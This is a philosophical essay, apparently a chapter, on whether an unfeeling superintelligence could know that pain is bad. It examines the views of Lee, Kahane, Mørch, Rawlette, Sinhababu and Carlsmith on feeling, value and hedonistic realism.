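Kahane cannot refute internalism just by pointing out that people in pain think about the pain, and not about their own motives, or that the badness seems to come from the pain. A careful internalist would expect this. *The authority and politics of epiphanic experience* interprets Bernard Williams, the best-known internalist, as holding that an agent's motives are expressed in her deliberation without her having to think about them. Certain other facts are reasons for her because she has those motives, yet she may find it natural to deny that the reasons depend on her. The paper compares this to arithmetic, where a pupil who says that two and three make five "for us" has misunderstood something. The case of the anaesthetic is better evidence for Kahane, because it concerns a reason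 that the agent seems to have had before she had any feelings about pain.

Kahane thought his argument raised similar problems for other subjectivist and constructivist theories, on which value depends on the attitudes or reasoning of agents. He did not use it against physicalism, although Mørch reports that he suggested someone might.

### Lee's thesis about feeling and value

Lee's *Metaethical Experientialism* defends the connection between feeling and badness as a general thesis. Metaethical experientialism is the view that phenomenal facts explain value facts about experiences. Phenomenal facts are purely about what certain kinds of experience are like, and these value facts are purely about which kinds are good or bad.

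Lee uses "explain" in a technical sense that combines two relations. One fact *epistemically entails* a second if anyone who knows the first is thereby in a position to know the second. One fact *metaphysically entails* a second if, whenever the first obtains, the second thereby obtains. So if the feel of the cook's burn explains its badness, any experience that feels like that is bad, and anyone who knows what it feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. They might still not know it, perhaps because they have never considered the question. Lee also assumes that the person understands the relevant concepts, including badness. By "bad" he means bad for its own sake and to some extent, so a painful injection can be bad and still well worth having.

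This contradicts a principle, which many philosophers trace to Hume, that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. Its defenders may object that "it hurts" implies "it is bad" only with the further premise that whatever hurts is bad, which is itself an ethical claim. Lee replies that "this is F" never logically implies "this is G" when F and G are different predicates, so the missing logical implication does not show that ethics is separate from description in any special way. Many philosophers think facts about particles entail facts about larger objects, though they disagree about why. Lee thinks one can likewise reasonably believe that the feel of pain entails its badness without being able to say why.

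Lee's direct evidence is an exercise in which the reader heats a skillet for three minutes, presses a hand against it for several seconds, and then asks whether anyone having exactly that kind of experience would be having a bad one. He accepts that this may not persuade a sceptic. Most of his case consists of replies to objections, because he wants to remove obstacles to admitting something he finds obvious.

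The thesis implies that a mind that knows how pain feels can know that pain is bad, but it doesn't rule out that a mind without this knowledge could find out some other way. Lee goes further. He imagines someone with a purely functional concept of pain, who can think about pain but doesn't know how it feels, and says that this concept would arguably not be enough for knowing that pain is bad. He refers readers to Kahane for a longer argument. The superintelligence's concept of pain is also purely functional, although far more detailed than anyone else's.

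This further claim has some plausibility. From the burn's causes and effects, the superintelligence can deduce that the cook will cry out, run for the tap and pay for painkillers. But a thermostat also works to end a certain state of a room, and nobody concludes that a cold room is bad for the thermostat. More detail would not obviously help. The superintelligence can rank thousands of pains by how hard people try to escape them, but if Lee is right, that does not put it in a position to know that any of them is bad. Lee thinks that someone who knows what an experience is like can usually tell at least roughly how good or bad it is. Kammerer would disagree about the superintelligence, since he thinks that a burn can be bad because the cook desperately wants it to stop. He can still accept that a cold room is not bad for the thermostat, because a thermostat has no desires.

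### What does not follow from the thesis

Lee's thesis is modest, since it would be true if even one fact about how an experience feels explained one fact about its value. He accepts that some pains are good, such as those of a deep massage or spicy food, because he thinks their goodness also depends on how they feel. Perhaps only a complete account of how an experience feels would establish its value, in which case knowing that it is painful would not be enough.

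The thesis does not imply hedonism, the view that only pleasures are good and only pains are bad. Someone can accept it and still believe that friendship and knowledge are good regardless of how they feel. Hedonistic realists such as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette and Neil Sinhababu, whose arguments Joe Carlsmith has criticised, make stronger claims about pleasure and pain. Lee also does not equate being bad with being painful. He finds it attractive to combine objective facts about the value of experiences with subjectivism about the rest of ethics, on which other things are valuable because people value them.

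This limits what the superintelligence would learn if engineers gave it a burn. It could know that the experience was bad. Lee takes no position on whether a thing's being bad implies that there is a reason to prevent it, or that anyone ought to. If it does, the superintelligence could learn about reasons or duties in the same way, but showing this would take an argument he does not give. Knowing that burns are bad would also not be enough for it to know whether people must keep their promises, or whether it is fair to burn one person to spare five.

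A thing can also be bad for someone or bad for the world. Lee favours the view that whatever is bad for an individual is also bad for the world, though he does not insist on it. A superintelligence that thought burns were bad for cooks, without thinking that they made the world worse, might treat this as only a fact about cooks.

### Whether pain is bad because people dislike it

Perhaps pain is bad only because people dislike it. If disliking a pain is just having a strong tendency to try to end it, the superintelligence knows all about that tendency, and so seems to know everything that makes pain bad. This is the most serious objection here because, if it succeeds, the superintelligence lacks no normative fact about pain, even if it does not know how pain feels.

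Lee replies that the feel of pain and the dislike of it might be related in three ways. If people dislike pain because it hurts, and the dislike makes it bad, then the hurting ultimately explains the badness. If pain hurts because people dislike it, the hurting can still explain the badness, since a fact that has an explanation can itself explain other facts. There is a real conflict with his thesis only if the feel and the dislike are independent. In that case, someone could have exactly the experience of a person under torture without disliking it. Lee finds this very hard to imagine, and adds that, if it were possible, it would be hard to believe that the experience was not bad for the person having it.

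In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane grants that the sensation of pain is bad only when the person dislikes it, as the reports of lobotomy and asymbolia patients suggest. Subjectivists take this to mean that the sensation is bad because the person wants it to stop, while objectivists take it to mean that the bad thing is the whole state of having the sensation and disliking it. Kahane calls this state suffering.

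The two views differ over what is rational. Suppose the cook wants the burn to stop but also has a peculiar desire for it to continue. The subjectivist must treat these desires as having equal standing, but the objectivist can say that the second is irrational. They also disagree about future pain. A person might dislike every pain while it lasts but not care about tomorrow's toothache. On the subjectivist view, that person may have no reason to call a dentist today.

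Kahane then points out that people can feel dislike, as they feel many other emotions and desires. Suffering may therefore be bad because of how the whole state feels, including the dislike. On this view, which he calls the Experiential Dislike Theory, pain is bad both because people dislike it and because of how it feels. He mentions a patient with a brain lesion who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder. The patient wanted to avoid the feeling but could not describe its quality, exact location or strength. Kahane thinks the patient was directly aware of the dislike, without any definite sensation to go with it.

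Kahane's main argument is that anyone who separates the badness of suffering from its feel must accept that hedonic inversion is conceivable, meaning that one person could be in agony while another, whose total experience was exactly the same, was enjoying it. He does not think anyone can make sense of this. Someone might suggest that a desire to be rid of a sensation changes how the sensation feels, but only as a side effect that has nothing to do with its badness. Kahane replies that if the link between the desire and the feel were only causal, inversion would again be possible, and if it were necessary, there would be little reason left to deny that the feel matters.

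This is a good argument that badness and feel go together. It does less to show that the superintelligence misses the badness, because a functionalist can also say that hedonic inversion is impossible. If the feel of suffering consists in its causes and effects, two people whose states work the same way have the same feel and suffer equally. The superintelligence would then know about both the feel and the badness. Kahane's view leads to BADNESS only if one also accepts GAP and FACT.

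### Whether the superintelligence knows the same fact in another way

Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts will say that the superintelligence knows the fact that makes the burn bad, but knows it as a fact about neurons. They may object to Lee that the feel of pain reveals its badness only to someone who thinks about it in the first person. Lee agrees that a person who knows the burn only as a neural state is not in a position to know that anything bad is happening. But that person does not know how the burn feels either, so the case is not a counterexample.

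Physicalists who accept Lee's thesis face a puzzle. If the fact that the burn hurts is a neural fact, the superintelligence knows that fact. And if phenomenal facts are facts about what experiences are like, then it would seem to know what the burn is like. Lee mentions two ways out without choosing between them. One can reject physicalism, or one can hold that knowing what an experience is like takes more than knowing the relevant fact, because one must also grasp that fact from the first-person point of view.

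If physicalism is false, as one of Lee's solutions holds, the superintelligence may lack a fact, as FACT requires, and that fact may reveal the badness of pain. If Lee's other solution is correct, the superintelligence lacks no fact about the burn, so FACT is false and BADNESS also fails, at least as the first section stated it. The superintelligence still could not work out from what it knows that the burn is bad, much like the thirsty traveller who does not realise that H2O is water. A defender of Lee could therefore give up the claim that the superintelligence lacks a fact and still keep most of the conclusion about it.

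### Whether reasoning or a dictionary could supply it

A superintelligence should be better than any human at discovering what follows from its concepts, but on Lee's view it might still not know that pain is bad. This could be so even if the truth is a priori, meaning that one can know it by reasoning alone. Lee says that nobody can know a truth a priori without the concepts needed to think it. He finds it plausible that one must grasp how pain feels to know a priori that pain is bad, and a functional concept of pain does not provide that.

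Lee himself thinks that "pain is bad" is a conceptual truth, but that only a being with the capacity for certain experiences can be competent with the concept of pain. He also thinks those experiences help to justify the belief, so he concludes that the knowledge is not a priori. Ball and Tye would object that the superintelligence can acquire the concept of pain from people who use it. If they are right, Lee has to say that the superintelligence possesses the concept without understanding it well enough to see that pain is bad. This resembles Alter's claim that one can possess a concept without mastering it.

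Critics also say that if the badness of pain is a priori, Lee's thesis is trivial, since an a priori truth follows from any fact. Lee replies that this sense of "follows" would make Hume's principle far too easy to refute. It is presumably a priori that nothing is both obligatory and impermissible, but hardly anyone thinks this ethical truth follows from descriptive facts in the sense that matters.

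Lee denies that "pain is bad" is analytic, that is, true by definition. If it were, the superintelligence could learn it from a dictionary, just as it could learn that bachelors are unmarried. Denying an analytic sentence should sound like nonsense, but a person who denies that pain is bad seems to be saying something false. It also seems impossible to turn "pain is bad" into a truth of logic by replacing its words with synonyms. And if the sentence were analytic, nihilists, who think that nothing is good or bad, would have to deny that there are any pains, which they obviously need not do.

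### The hedonic invert

A perfectly rational agent might be able to know any descriptive fact and still deny any ethical one. If so, a superintelligence that felt a burn could still rationally judge that the burn was good. Philosophers have defended the possibility of rational agents with very strange values. Sharon Street, for example, discusses Future Tuesday Indifference, in which someone does not care about pain that will come on a Tuesday.

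Lee describes a stranger agent, the *hedonic invert*. The invert feels pain in the same circumstances as other people, and it hurts just as much. After burning a hand, the invert knows exactly what the experience was like and judges it to be good on that basis. Lee knows of nobody who has argued that an ideally rational agent could think that pain is good and pleasure is bad. Even philosophers who accept other ethical eccentrics tend to think that something is wrong with the invert's reasoning.

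His thesis would explain why. The invert's knowledge of how the burn feels supports the belief that it is bad, but the invert infers the opposite from it. Like a shopkeeper who sees that the till is empty and infers that there is money in it, the invert makes a worse mistake than failing to draw a conclusion.

The invert may seem so odd for another reason. Lee does not say what the invert does after the burn. If the invert screams, runs for the tap and buys painkillers, we may doubt that the invert believes the burn was good. If the invert deliberately touches the stove again, we may doubt that the burn hurt as much as it hurts other people. Either way, the invert is hard to imagine for reasons that have little to do with whether the feel of pain entails its badness.

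An unfeeling superintelligence that thought pain was good would not be a hedonic invert, because it would not know how pain feels. If pain is bad, it would be wrong, but it would not be defying the evidence Lee has in mind. If engineers then made it feel a burn and it still thought pain was good, it would become an invert. Lee would have to say that, despite its intelligence, it was reasoning badly about its own experience.

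### An evolutionary explanation of the belief

The superintelligence could probably explain in detail why people believe pain is bad. Animals that tried to escape injury left more descendants, including the people who now hold this belief. This explanation does not seem to require that pain really is bad, so some philosophers would say it undermines, or debunks, the belief.

Lee replies that an evolutionary explanation cannot undermine a belief by itself, because nearly every human belief has one. A debunker must argue that people would have held the belief even if the relevant facts had been different, which requires at least being able to conceive of those facts being different. But if Lee's thesis is true, nobody who knows how a burn feels can conceive of an experience that feels exactly the same and is not bad. On this view, evolution might have made hot stoves pleasant to touch, but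 it could not have made the feeling the cook actually had good or even neutral.

This reply depends on the thesis it defends, and Lee claims only that debunking arguments should not move someone who already accepts that thesis. A determined debunker would also explain the inconceivability, for example by pointing to how people recoil from the thought of a burn.

The superintelligence might easily conceive of an agonising burn that was not bad. Lee would say this is because it does not know how a burn feels, while a debunker would say it is because it has not inherited the human bias. Both would expect it to describe such a burn without hesitation, so its description would not help show who is right.

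### Whether there is a fact to miss

Mørch considers the result of using the normative argument against physicalism, as Kahane suggested. It would differ from her own argument only in its second premise, which would be that people cannot know certain normative facts, rather than explanatory ones, without experience.

Mørch warns that physicalists have more ways to resist this version than to resist hers. For example, they can say that feeling pain gives people a normative ability or concept, but no awareness of an objective normative fact. She mentions prescriptive and expressive abilities and concepts as candidates. Expressivists, for instance, hold that people who call a burn bad are expressing their opposition to it. On this view, the cook's first burn would have produced a strong opposition to burns, and the ability to bring it to mind near a hot pan, without revealing any fact about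 value.

However, it is not obvious which normative ability the superintelligence lacks. It can already tell people to keep their hands off the stove, and if its builders gave it the goal of preventing burns, it already opposes burns in practice. The defender of normative abilities will have to say that it lacks the ability to oppose burns *because of how they feel*. But this reintroduces phenomenal knowledge, just as defenders of Lewis had to introduce introspection.

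Lee suggests that people who deny that ethical claims state facts might restate his thesis in their own terms. They could say that if someone knows how a burn feels, it is fitting for them to have the attitude people express by calling that feeling bad. The superintelligence would then lack the knowledge that makes the attitude fitting, but there would be no fact about value for it to miss.

The other way to resist the argument is to deny that there are any normative facts. David Chalmers, in a 1996 passage that Mørch quotes, wrote that "Moral facts are not phenomena that force themselves on us" and that people can, if necessary, deny that they exist. He thought that nobody could deny phenomenal properties in this way. Mørch's own argument does not depend on moral realism, which she counts as an advantage. She adds that some physicalists may find it harder to deny that pain has the power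 to make people avoid it than to deny that pain is bad.

Kahane found Chalmers's remark odd and replied in a footnote that the badness of pain seems to force itself on people just as phenomenal properties do, and that it "imposes itself on us through a phenomenal property". His reply is far more convincing about burns than it would be about promises or property rights, which nobody feels the way they feel a burn. It also fits Lee's view that value facts about experiences may have a different status from the rest of ethics.

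Lee gives another reason to think that the badness belongs to the pain itself and is not just something that pain represents. Suppose a person learns that a demon has made them hallucinate their whole life. They might conclude that the tomato they saw on the table was never there, but they would hardly conclude that nothing bad had ever happened when they felt pain. If pain merely represented something bad, that bad thing might turn out to have been missing too. A nihilist can accept the story, though, and say that what the victim cannot doubt is that it hurt, not that it was bad.

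## Hedonistic realism and the objection that feeling pain reveals no value

Hedonistic realists hold that pleasure is objectively good and pain objectively bad, and that people know this through the feelings themselves. They think a nihilist who admits that a burn hurts but denies that it is bad is mistaken, because in the most basic sense of "bad" the hurting and the badness are the same thing. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette and Neil Sinhababu have both defended this view at length. Joe Carlsmith objects that feeling pain teaches people more about what the world is like but nothing about value. If he is right, the unfeeling superintelligence may lack some knowledge of the world, but not a fact about value that people learn from being hurt.

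### Badness as a feeling

Rawlette set out her theory in a dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008, as Sharon Hewitt), and later in a book, *The Feeling of Value* (2016). In the dissertation she discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagined one world with objective values built into it and another in which those values have been destroyed. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, so Hare saw no difference between the worlds and concluded that objective values were superfluous. Rawlette replies that people are part of the world too. If value is part of how their experiences feel, it cannot disappear while their experiences stay the same.

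She proposes that pain, dislike, depression, fear and despair all share one felt quality, badness, and that pleasure, liking, happiness and peacefulness share the opposite quality, goodness. (Peacefulness without goodness, she says, would be boredom.) She calls these qualities *normative qualia*. "The feeling itself is badness", she writes. In her view, a burn does not make the cook aware of some further bad thing, as indignation might make someone aware of an injustice. Anything else, such as a loose pan handle, is bad only because it tends to produce bad feelings or prevent good ones.

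Rawlette uses "objective" to mean independent of anyone's judgements. Suppose two people see a couple with many children. One approves of large families and enjoys the sight, while the other disapproves and finds it unpleasant. Their opinions determine what each of them feels, but in Rawlette's view no opinion can make the unpleasant feeling good.

She also has to show that badness is a feeling and not just a tendency to avoid things. One of her examples is a patient of C. W. Sem-Jacobsen, who stimulated people's brains through implanted electrodes. The patient smiled and laughed when he stimulated what researchers took to be a pleasure region, but one day she said angrily that she was fed up and did not enjoy it at all. Conversely, people with severed spinal cords may pull a leg away from something harmful, in a way that looks deliberate, and report no pain. Newborn babies cannot plan to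 avoid anything, yet most people believe they can be in pain.

Rawlette admits that such cases are inconclusive. A functionalist can say that pain has many effects besides smiles and withdrawn legs, including some on memory, attention and speech. Sem-Jacobsen's patient had some of the effects of displeasure without others, and the superintelligence would know which. The cases show that badness is not simply avoidance behaviour, but they don't show that functional knowledge would leave it out.

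### What the machine would mean by "bad"

Rawlette also thinks that people get their concepts of good and bad from normative qualia, much as they get the concept of red from seeing red things. A child who feels fear, pain and sadness acquires a basic idea of badness. The child later develops this into the ideas that something can be bad because of its effects, bad for one person but good for another, or bad all things considered.

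The philosopher Crispin Wright doubted that any experience could give a child moral concepts in this way. He wrote that a small child who gets upset when a jockey whips a horse may only be afraid of the hooves or the jockey's mask. To disapprove of the jockey, the child would have to understand what was happening to the horse. Rawlette agrees about disapproval, but she thinks Wright overlooked the fright, which feels bad whether or not the child understands anything.

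According to Rawlette, nobody can convey normative qualia to someone who has never had them, just as nobody can convey colour to a person born blind. The superintelligence would therefore lack the concept of intrinsic badness (badness that does not depend on a thing's effects) and could not even wonder whether burns have it. It would lack more than the agent Kahane described, who has never felt pain but may have been lonely or afraid. On Rawlette's view, that agent may therefore know what badness is without having felt it in a burn.

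The superintelligence would still use the word "bad", for instance of a knife that does not cut. It might also have what *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) calls functional valence, which covers the effects of good and bad feelings on behaviour and thought, except any that make a state conscious. It would then steer away from certain states and might call them bad. Rawlette would say that it still had no idea of something that *justifies* avoiding it. She accepts that people can use "good" merely to express approval, and presumably the machine could too. But if the machine and the cook both called a burn bad, only the cook would mean that it was worth avoiding for its own sake.

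Understanding justification may not require feeling, however. The superintelligence knows when evidence justifies a conclusion, so one might expect it to understand what it would be for something to justify an action. Rawlette's answer is that any objective reasons for belief must themselves derive from the value of experiences. This is hard to accept, because it seems to imply that the superintelligence does not fully understand what a good reason for a belief is, although it reasons better than anyone.

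### Whether "pain is good" makes sense

Rawlette holds that unpleasant feelings are intrinsically bad by definition. This makes her theory a target of G. E. Moore's open question argument. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", Moore argued, then asking whether pleasure is good would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But people can take the first question seriously. Allan Gibbard turned the argument into a test of coherence. If two concepts are the same, nobody can coherently say that something falls under one but not the other.

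Rawlette accepts the test but thinks people misapply it. Someone who says that a pleasant taste is not always good may be thinking of cake's effect on the heart, or of a guilty memory that goes with the taste. She therefore asks readers to consider the claim that all unpleasant experiences are intrinsically and unqualifiedly good, and expects them to suspect that it makes no sense. Gibbard might say that it makes sense but is crazy, like the view of Philippa Foot's imagined man who thinks it good to clasp one's hands, for no further reason. Rawlette answers that if someone said this about pain, she would not know what they meant by "good".

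Her choice of sentence helps her case, because a person who calls agony good is hard to understand. A nihilist who says that agony is neither good nor bad is much easier to follow. Lee made much the same point in denying that "pain is bad" is true by definition.

### Sinhababu's argument from reliability

Sinhababu agrees with Rawlette that pleasure is goodness, but also agrees with Moore that this is not true by definition. He compares it with the discovery that water is H2O. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, offers the following argument, slightly reworded here:

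1. The reliability of a process that produces beliefs is the probability that those beliefs are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection is reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.
4. Therefore, pleasure is probably the only good thing.

He means the argument to cover the badness of displeasure too. The first premise is a definition. If 954 of the 1,000 beliefs a process produces are true, then without further information one should give any belief it produces a 95.4% chance of being true.

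Phenomenal introspection, in the second premise, is attending to an experience to find out what it is like. Sinhababu points out that people rely on it all the time, for example when they notice that sounds have volume. He takes introspection's accuracy about volume and brightness as a reason to trust it about goodness, just as the accuracy of Galileo's telescope about distant things on Earth was a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, he mentions that he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, then eats or drinks something nice and is convinced again. He adds that even Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the strongest critics of introspection, concedes that people can tell whether they are in serious pain.

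Sinhababu supports the third premise by pointing to how widely people disagree about morality. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women, partly because they slept with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a detail of a happy ending. Many societies have thought genocide permissible or even a duty. When people contradict each other about an objective matter, at least one side is wrong, so the processes behind most moral beliefs must often produce errors. Evolutionary debunking gives another reason to distrust these processes. Sinhababu thinks introspection is more reliable because an animal that could not tell what it was experiencing would have been bad at perceiving its surroundings.

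### Using the argument second-hand

The superintelligence has no pain of its own to introspect, but it can examine people who have felt pain. Sinhababu calls trust in other people's moral views only *dependently* reliable, meaning that it leads to truth only if what they say is true. But if the cook's introspection is reliable, a machine that accepts the cook's report that the burn is bad will probably be right too. Sinhababu says in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* that scientific instruments and communication with others extend people's experience beyond their bodily limits.

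The machine might use the argument better than people do. It could tell from a brain scan whether someone who called a pleasure wicked was attending to the pleasure or repeating what a strict parent had said. It would then become a hedonist without ever having enjoyed or suffered anything, because it would have to accept what people say about the value of their feelings and doubt almost everything else they had told it about right and wrong.

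However, the machine can only infer that introspection is reliable about badness from its reliability on other matters. It can check people's reports of volume against the sounds they heard, but it has nothing to check their reports of badness against. The cook cannot check them in this way either, but if Sinhababu is right, the cook does not need to, because the badness is there in the experience. Introspection's accuracy about volume is good evidence of its accuracy about badness only if badness is part of how pain feels.

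The superintelligence might also understand very little of what it had accepted. Sinhababu says that people without feelings such as hope and guilt would find goodness and rightness as hard to understand as yellow is for someone who has never experienced it. He thinks that psychopaths, who are deficient in moral feelings, cannot acquire moral concepts from their own experience. The superintelligence has no feelings at all, so at best it would have good evidence that "burns are bad" is true.

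### Carlsmith's nihilist

Carlsmith presents his objection in the essay *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). For the sake of argument, he grants the hedonist that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, that all pleasures share a distinctive feeling, and even that consciousness is not physical. He also grants that people are unusually sure that pain is bad, but he disputes that this confidence has a special source that makes it safer than confidence in other moral beliefs. He writes mainly about pleasure but says that all his points apply to pain.

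His argument is a dilemma about whether value is *natural*. He uses this word broadly, for anything that belongs to how the world is, as opposed to how it ought to be, so even a non-physical experience would count as natural. Non-naturalist realists think badness is something beyond all such facts, whereas naturalist realists think it is one of the natural properties.

In its standard form, non-naturalism implies that values have no effects on anything. If goodness had belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, or had not existed at all, people would have formed the same moral beliefs, so it is hard to see how those beliefs could be justified. Carlsmith argues that acquaintance with pain does not help, because it is acquaintance with a feeling, and on this view the badness of pain is something beyond the feeling.

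He makes the point with a dialogue between a hedonist and a nihilist, given here with pain in place of pleasure. The hedonist asks whether pain feels bad, and the nihilist says it does. The hedonist asks whether the nihilist could be mistaken about how it feels, and the nihilist says no. The hedonist concludes that the nihilist cannot be mistaken that pain is bad. But the nihilist agreed only that pain feels bad, and meant this only as a description of what burns and toothaches are like. "Feels bad" can also mean that the feeling is something to prevent, or that there is a reason to end it. The hedonist treated the nihilist's description as a judgement about what there is reason to do.

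The nihilist has been burnt and knows what it is like, so if he doesn't know that pain is bad, the reason cannot be that he has never felt it. If engineers gave the superintelligence a burn, it would learn how the cook felt, but it could then say what the nihilist says, and whether that feeling was bad would still be an open question for it.

A hedonist might reply that acquaintance with pain includes acquaintance with all of its properties, including its badness. Carlsmith sees no reason to believe this. If a cook burns a hand on a Tuesday, the pain has the property of occurring on a Tuesday, but the cook does not learn that from the feeling. Carlsmith allows that acquaintance may reveal all of a pain's phenomenal properties, just as someone can find brightness by introspecting on an experience of yellow. But on the non-naturalist view, badness is not a phenomenal property.

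The hedonist could add a special faculty for detecting non-natural value, such as rational intuition, but people who aren't hedonists can claim to have it too. Carlsmith imagines a physicist, Phoebe, who has refused in writing to enter an experience machine, which would give her pleasant illusions for the rest of her life. Her neighbour Allan, who believes that only pleasure and pain matter, drugs her and puts her in one. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and has a strong intuition that Allan has wronged her, even though she now has more pleasure than before. If intuition can detect non-natural value, Wendell's intuition has as good a claim to do so as a hedonist's intuition about pain. And since this faculty does not work through acquaintance with feelings, nothing shows that a mind without feelings must lack it.

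### If badness is a natural property

If badness is a natural property, there is no special mystery about how people could know of it, but they need a theory of which natural property "bad" refers to. The word might refer to whatever property causes people to use it, or to whatever property plays a certain role in a mature version of ordinary morality. Rawlette thinks it refers to the way unpleasant experiences feel. Once people have settled on a theory, they can find out which things are bad by ordinary investigation. Carlsmith objects that people cannot learn which theory is correct by feeling pain.

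In another dialogue, a hedonist tries to persuade Wendell to give up his intuition about Phoebe but keep his belief that the pleasure of a hot bath is good. Wendell agrees that he is directly acquainted with how pleasant the bath is. When he asks why he should think that goodness is pleasantness, the hedonist offers to send him a chapter by Rawlette. Wendell asks whether he will know by direct acquaintance that its claims are true.

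The superintelligence is better than any human at working out what people mean by their words. If "bad" refers to whatever property causes people to use the word, the machine will probably identify that property before any philosopher does, and it will not matter much that it has never felt pain. If Rawlette is right, it will learn that "bad" refers to the way pain feels, but it will not know how pain feels.

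The second half of the dilemma therefore leaves open whether BADNESS is true. If Rawlette's definition is correct, BADNESS is true, however people come to know the definition. Carlsmith argues that the cook's burn gives the cook little reason to accept it. But if the definition is correct, BADNESS is less interesting than it seemed, because the nihilist already agrees that burns have a certain feel. He and Rawlette would disagree only about whether "badness" is the right name for that feel. Carlsmith suspects that many disputes between naturalists are verbal in this way, and if this one is, BADNESS adds nothing to FACT except the word "badness".

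Many realists would find that disappointing. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher Bastian Stern, who cares deeply about whether suffering is bad in the way it strikes people as bad. Stern sees little reason to care about goodness if it is merely whatever property regulates the use of the word "good". Someone who hopes a superintelligence will discover that suffering is bad presumably hopes it will learn more than which property regulates the use of the word "bad".

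### What Rawlette and Sinhababu can say in reply

Rawlette can refuse to choose between Carlsmith's alternatives because she denies that a fact must be either about how the world is or about how it ought to be. She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two remain, and the scientist finds that only "good" and "bad" describe them accurately. On this view, the nihilist has no neutral way to describe them. Rawlette expects critics to accuse her of confusing two senses of "bad", and says that she treats them as the same on purpose. She agrees with Moore that goodness cannot be defined in non-normative terms, because she thinks the feeling is itself normative.

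This complaint about Carlsmith's terms is fair, because he defines "natural" as descriptive rather than evaluative, which leaves no room for a property that is both. But Rawlette says that her claim about the feeling rests on no further argument, so she has little to offer someone who does not find it obvious. The nihilist can write "hurts" on the scientist's list where Rawlette would write "bad", and say that the list is complete.

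Rawlette could try to support her account of where the concept of badness comes from. Carlsmith's Wendell objects that it makes a specific claim about his own past, which he can hardly check by introspection. Psychologists could study how children acquire the concept, but every child has felt something unpleasant, so there would be no comparison group. An unfeeling superintelligence could provide the comparison. If it began by itself to distinguish things that are bad in themselves from things that merely get in its way, that would be evidence against Rawlette's account. But it must not have learned to talk about badness from people, because a machine trained on human writing would draw the distinction whether or not it understood it.

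Sinhababu's argument does not depend on a definition, but it faces a similar problem. He concedes that even if pleasure and goodness are identical, someone could detect pleasure without being in a position to detect goodness, just as people detected water before they knew any chemistry. He advises readers to introspect, and cites Robert Shaver and Shelly Kagan, who find the badness of pain evident, or nearly so, to anyone who experiences it. But the nihilist has introspected too, and found only that pain hurts. Sinhababu attributes some people's belief that their pleasures are bad to other influences, such as guilt about sex. A similar explanation need not apply to the nihilist, who may feel no guilt and may just be cautious about what he infers from a feeling.

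Sinhababu has a second argument, the Universality Argument, for critics who say that introspection cannot detect moral value. Its first premise is that something is good if it should please every possible moral perceiver, meaning anyone who could have pleasant or unpleasant feelings and take them to represent objective features of reality. The second is that what *should* please people is what makes their pleasure accurate. The third is that a feeling is accurate when it resembles its object, as a portrait resembles its sitter. Horror at the cook's burn is accurate because both the horror and the burn are unpleasant, while delight would be inaccurate. Sinhababu concludes that goodness is pleasure.

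The premises of this argument are claims about moral concepts and about what makes a feeling accurate, and nobody learns them by feeling pain. Carlsmith would expect this of a naturalist theory. The premise about resemblance is also open to doubt, since a feeling might represent something without resembling it. Sinhababu himself thinks that colour experiences may be accurate without resembling anything in objects. He insists on resemblance for moral feelings because otherwise different minds could have different feelings about the same thing and all be accurate, but this reason will persuade only people who already believe that moral truth is the same for every mind.

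The argument also has an odd consequence for the superintelligence, which is not a moral perceiver because it has no feelings. On Sinhababu's theory, pain is bad, and any possible mind that was delighted by the cook's burn would be misperceiving it. But the superintelligence feels nothing about the burn, so it has no feeling that could be inaccurate. The theory therefore does not imply that a mind incapable of feeling is mistaken about pain.

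Lee's weaker thesis, that the feel of pain entails its badness, doesn't need a definition or a theory of accuracy, but the nihilist can still deny that he sees the entailment. One can also accept that pain is bad because of how it feels without being a hedonistic realist. Hawkins argues in *Subjectivists Should Say* that unpleasant sensations are bad for a person unless the person likes or values them, in which case they are good. On her view, the cook's attitudes matter as well as the feeling.

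Rawlette and the nihilist disagree about whether someone can know exactly how a burn feels and still sensibly ask whether it is bad in any way at all. Both have felt pain, so Carlsmith is right that direct acquaintance does not answer this question. But he has not shown that the nihilist's description of the burn is complete, and Rawlette can maintain that it leaves something out.

### The mystery view

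Carlsmith does not think hedonistic realists are entirely wrong to connect value with consciousness. People who believe in non-physical experiences face a problem much like the one non-naturalists face about value. As Jackson came to worry, if pain were non-physical, it would not cause the cook to say "It hurts."

Carlsmith thinks the best response is probably reductionism about both consciousness and value. But like many people, he finds this hard to accept about consciousness. Those who resist it in effect assume that people say they are conscious because they are, though nobody can explain how. If that has some unknown explanation, people's knowledge of non-natural value might have one too. Carlsmith calls this the *mystery view* and treats it as the main alternative to his own more reductionist position.

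The mystery view gives hedonists little support. Carlsmith notes that mathematics raises a somewhat similar problem, since numbers do not cause anyone's beliefs about them. Whatever explains people's knowledge of numbers, experiences and values might apply to Wendell's intuition about Phoebe as well as to the cook's belief about burns. Carlsmith's best guess is that feelings would have no special status.

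Whether the superintelligence could have such knowledge depends on what the knowledge requires. If people know about mathematics and value through the same ability, a machine that can do mathematics might also be able to know that pain is bad without ever having felt it. If that ability requires consciousness, the superintelligence lacks it and could know neither that the burn was bad nor that Allan wronged Phoebe. A philosophical Vulcan might be able to know both, because it is conscious.

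## Whether the badness of pain can be learned without feeling pain

Suppose that pain is bad and that people can learn this by feeling it. There might still be other ways to learn it, just as someone can learn that a bath is too hot by getting in or by using a thermometer. If the unfeeling superintelligence can learn that the cook's burn is bad by listening to people or by reasoning, BADNESS is false.

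### Taking the cook's word for it

The simplest way for a superintelligence that has never suffered to learn that pain is bad would be to ask someone who has felt it. A cook who has been burned could tell it that the pain was bad in itself, apart from the blister and the lost wages, and it could believe her. On most subjects, believing a sincere and well-informed speaker is enough for knowledge. People know when they were born, for example, only because someone told them.

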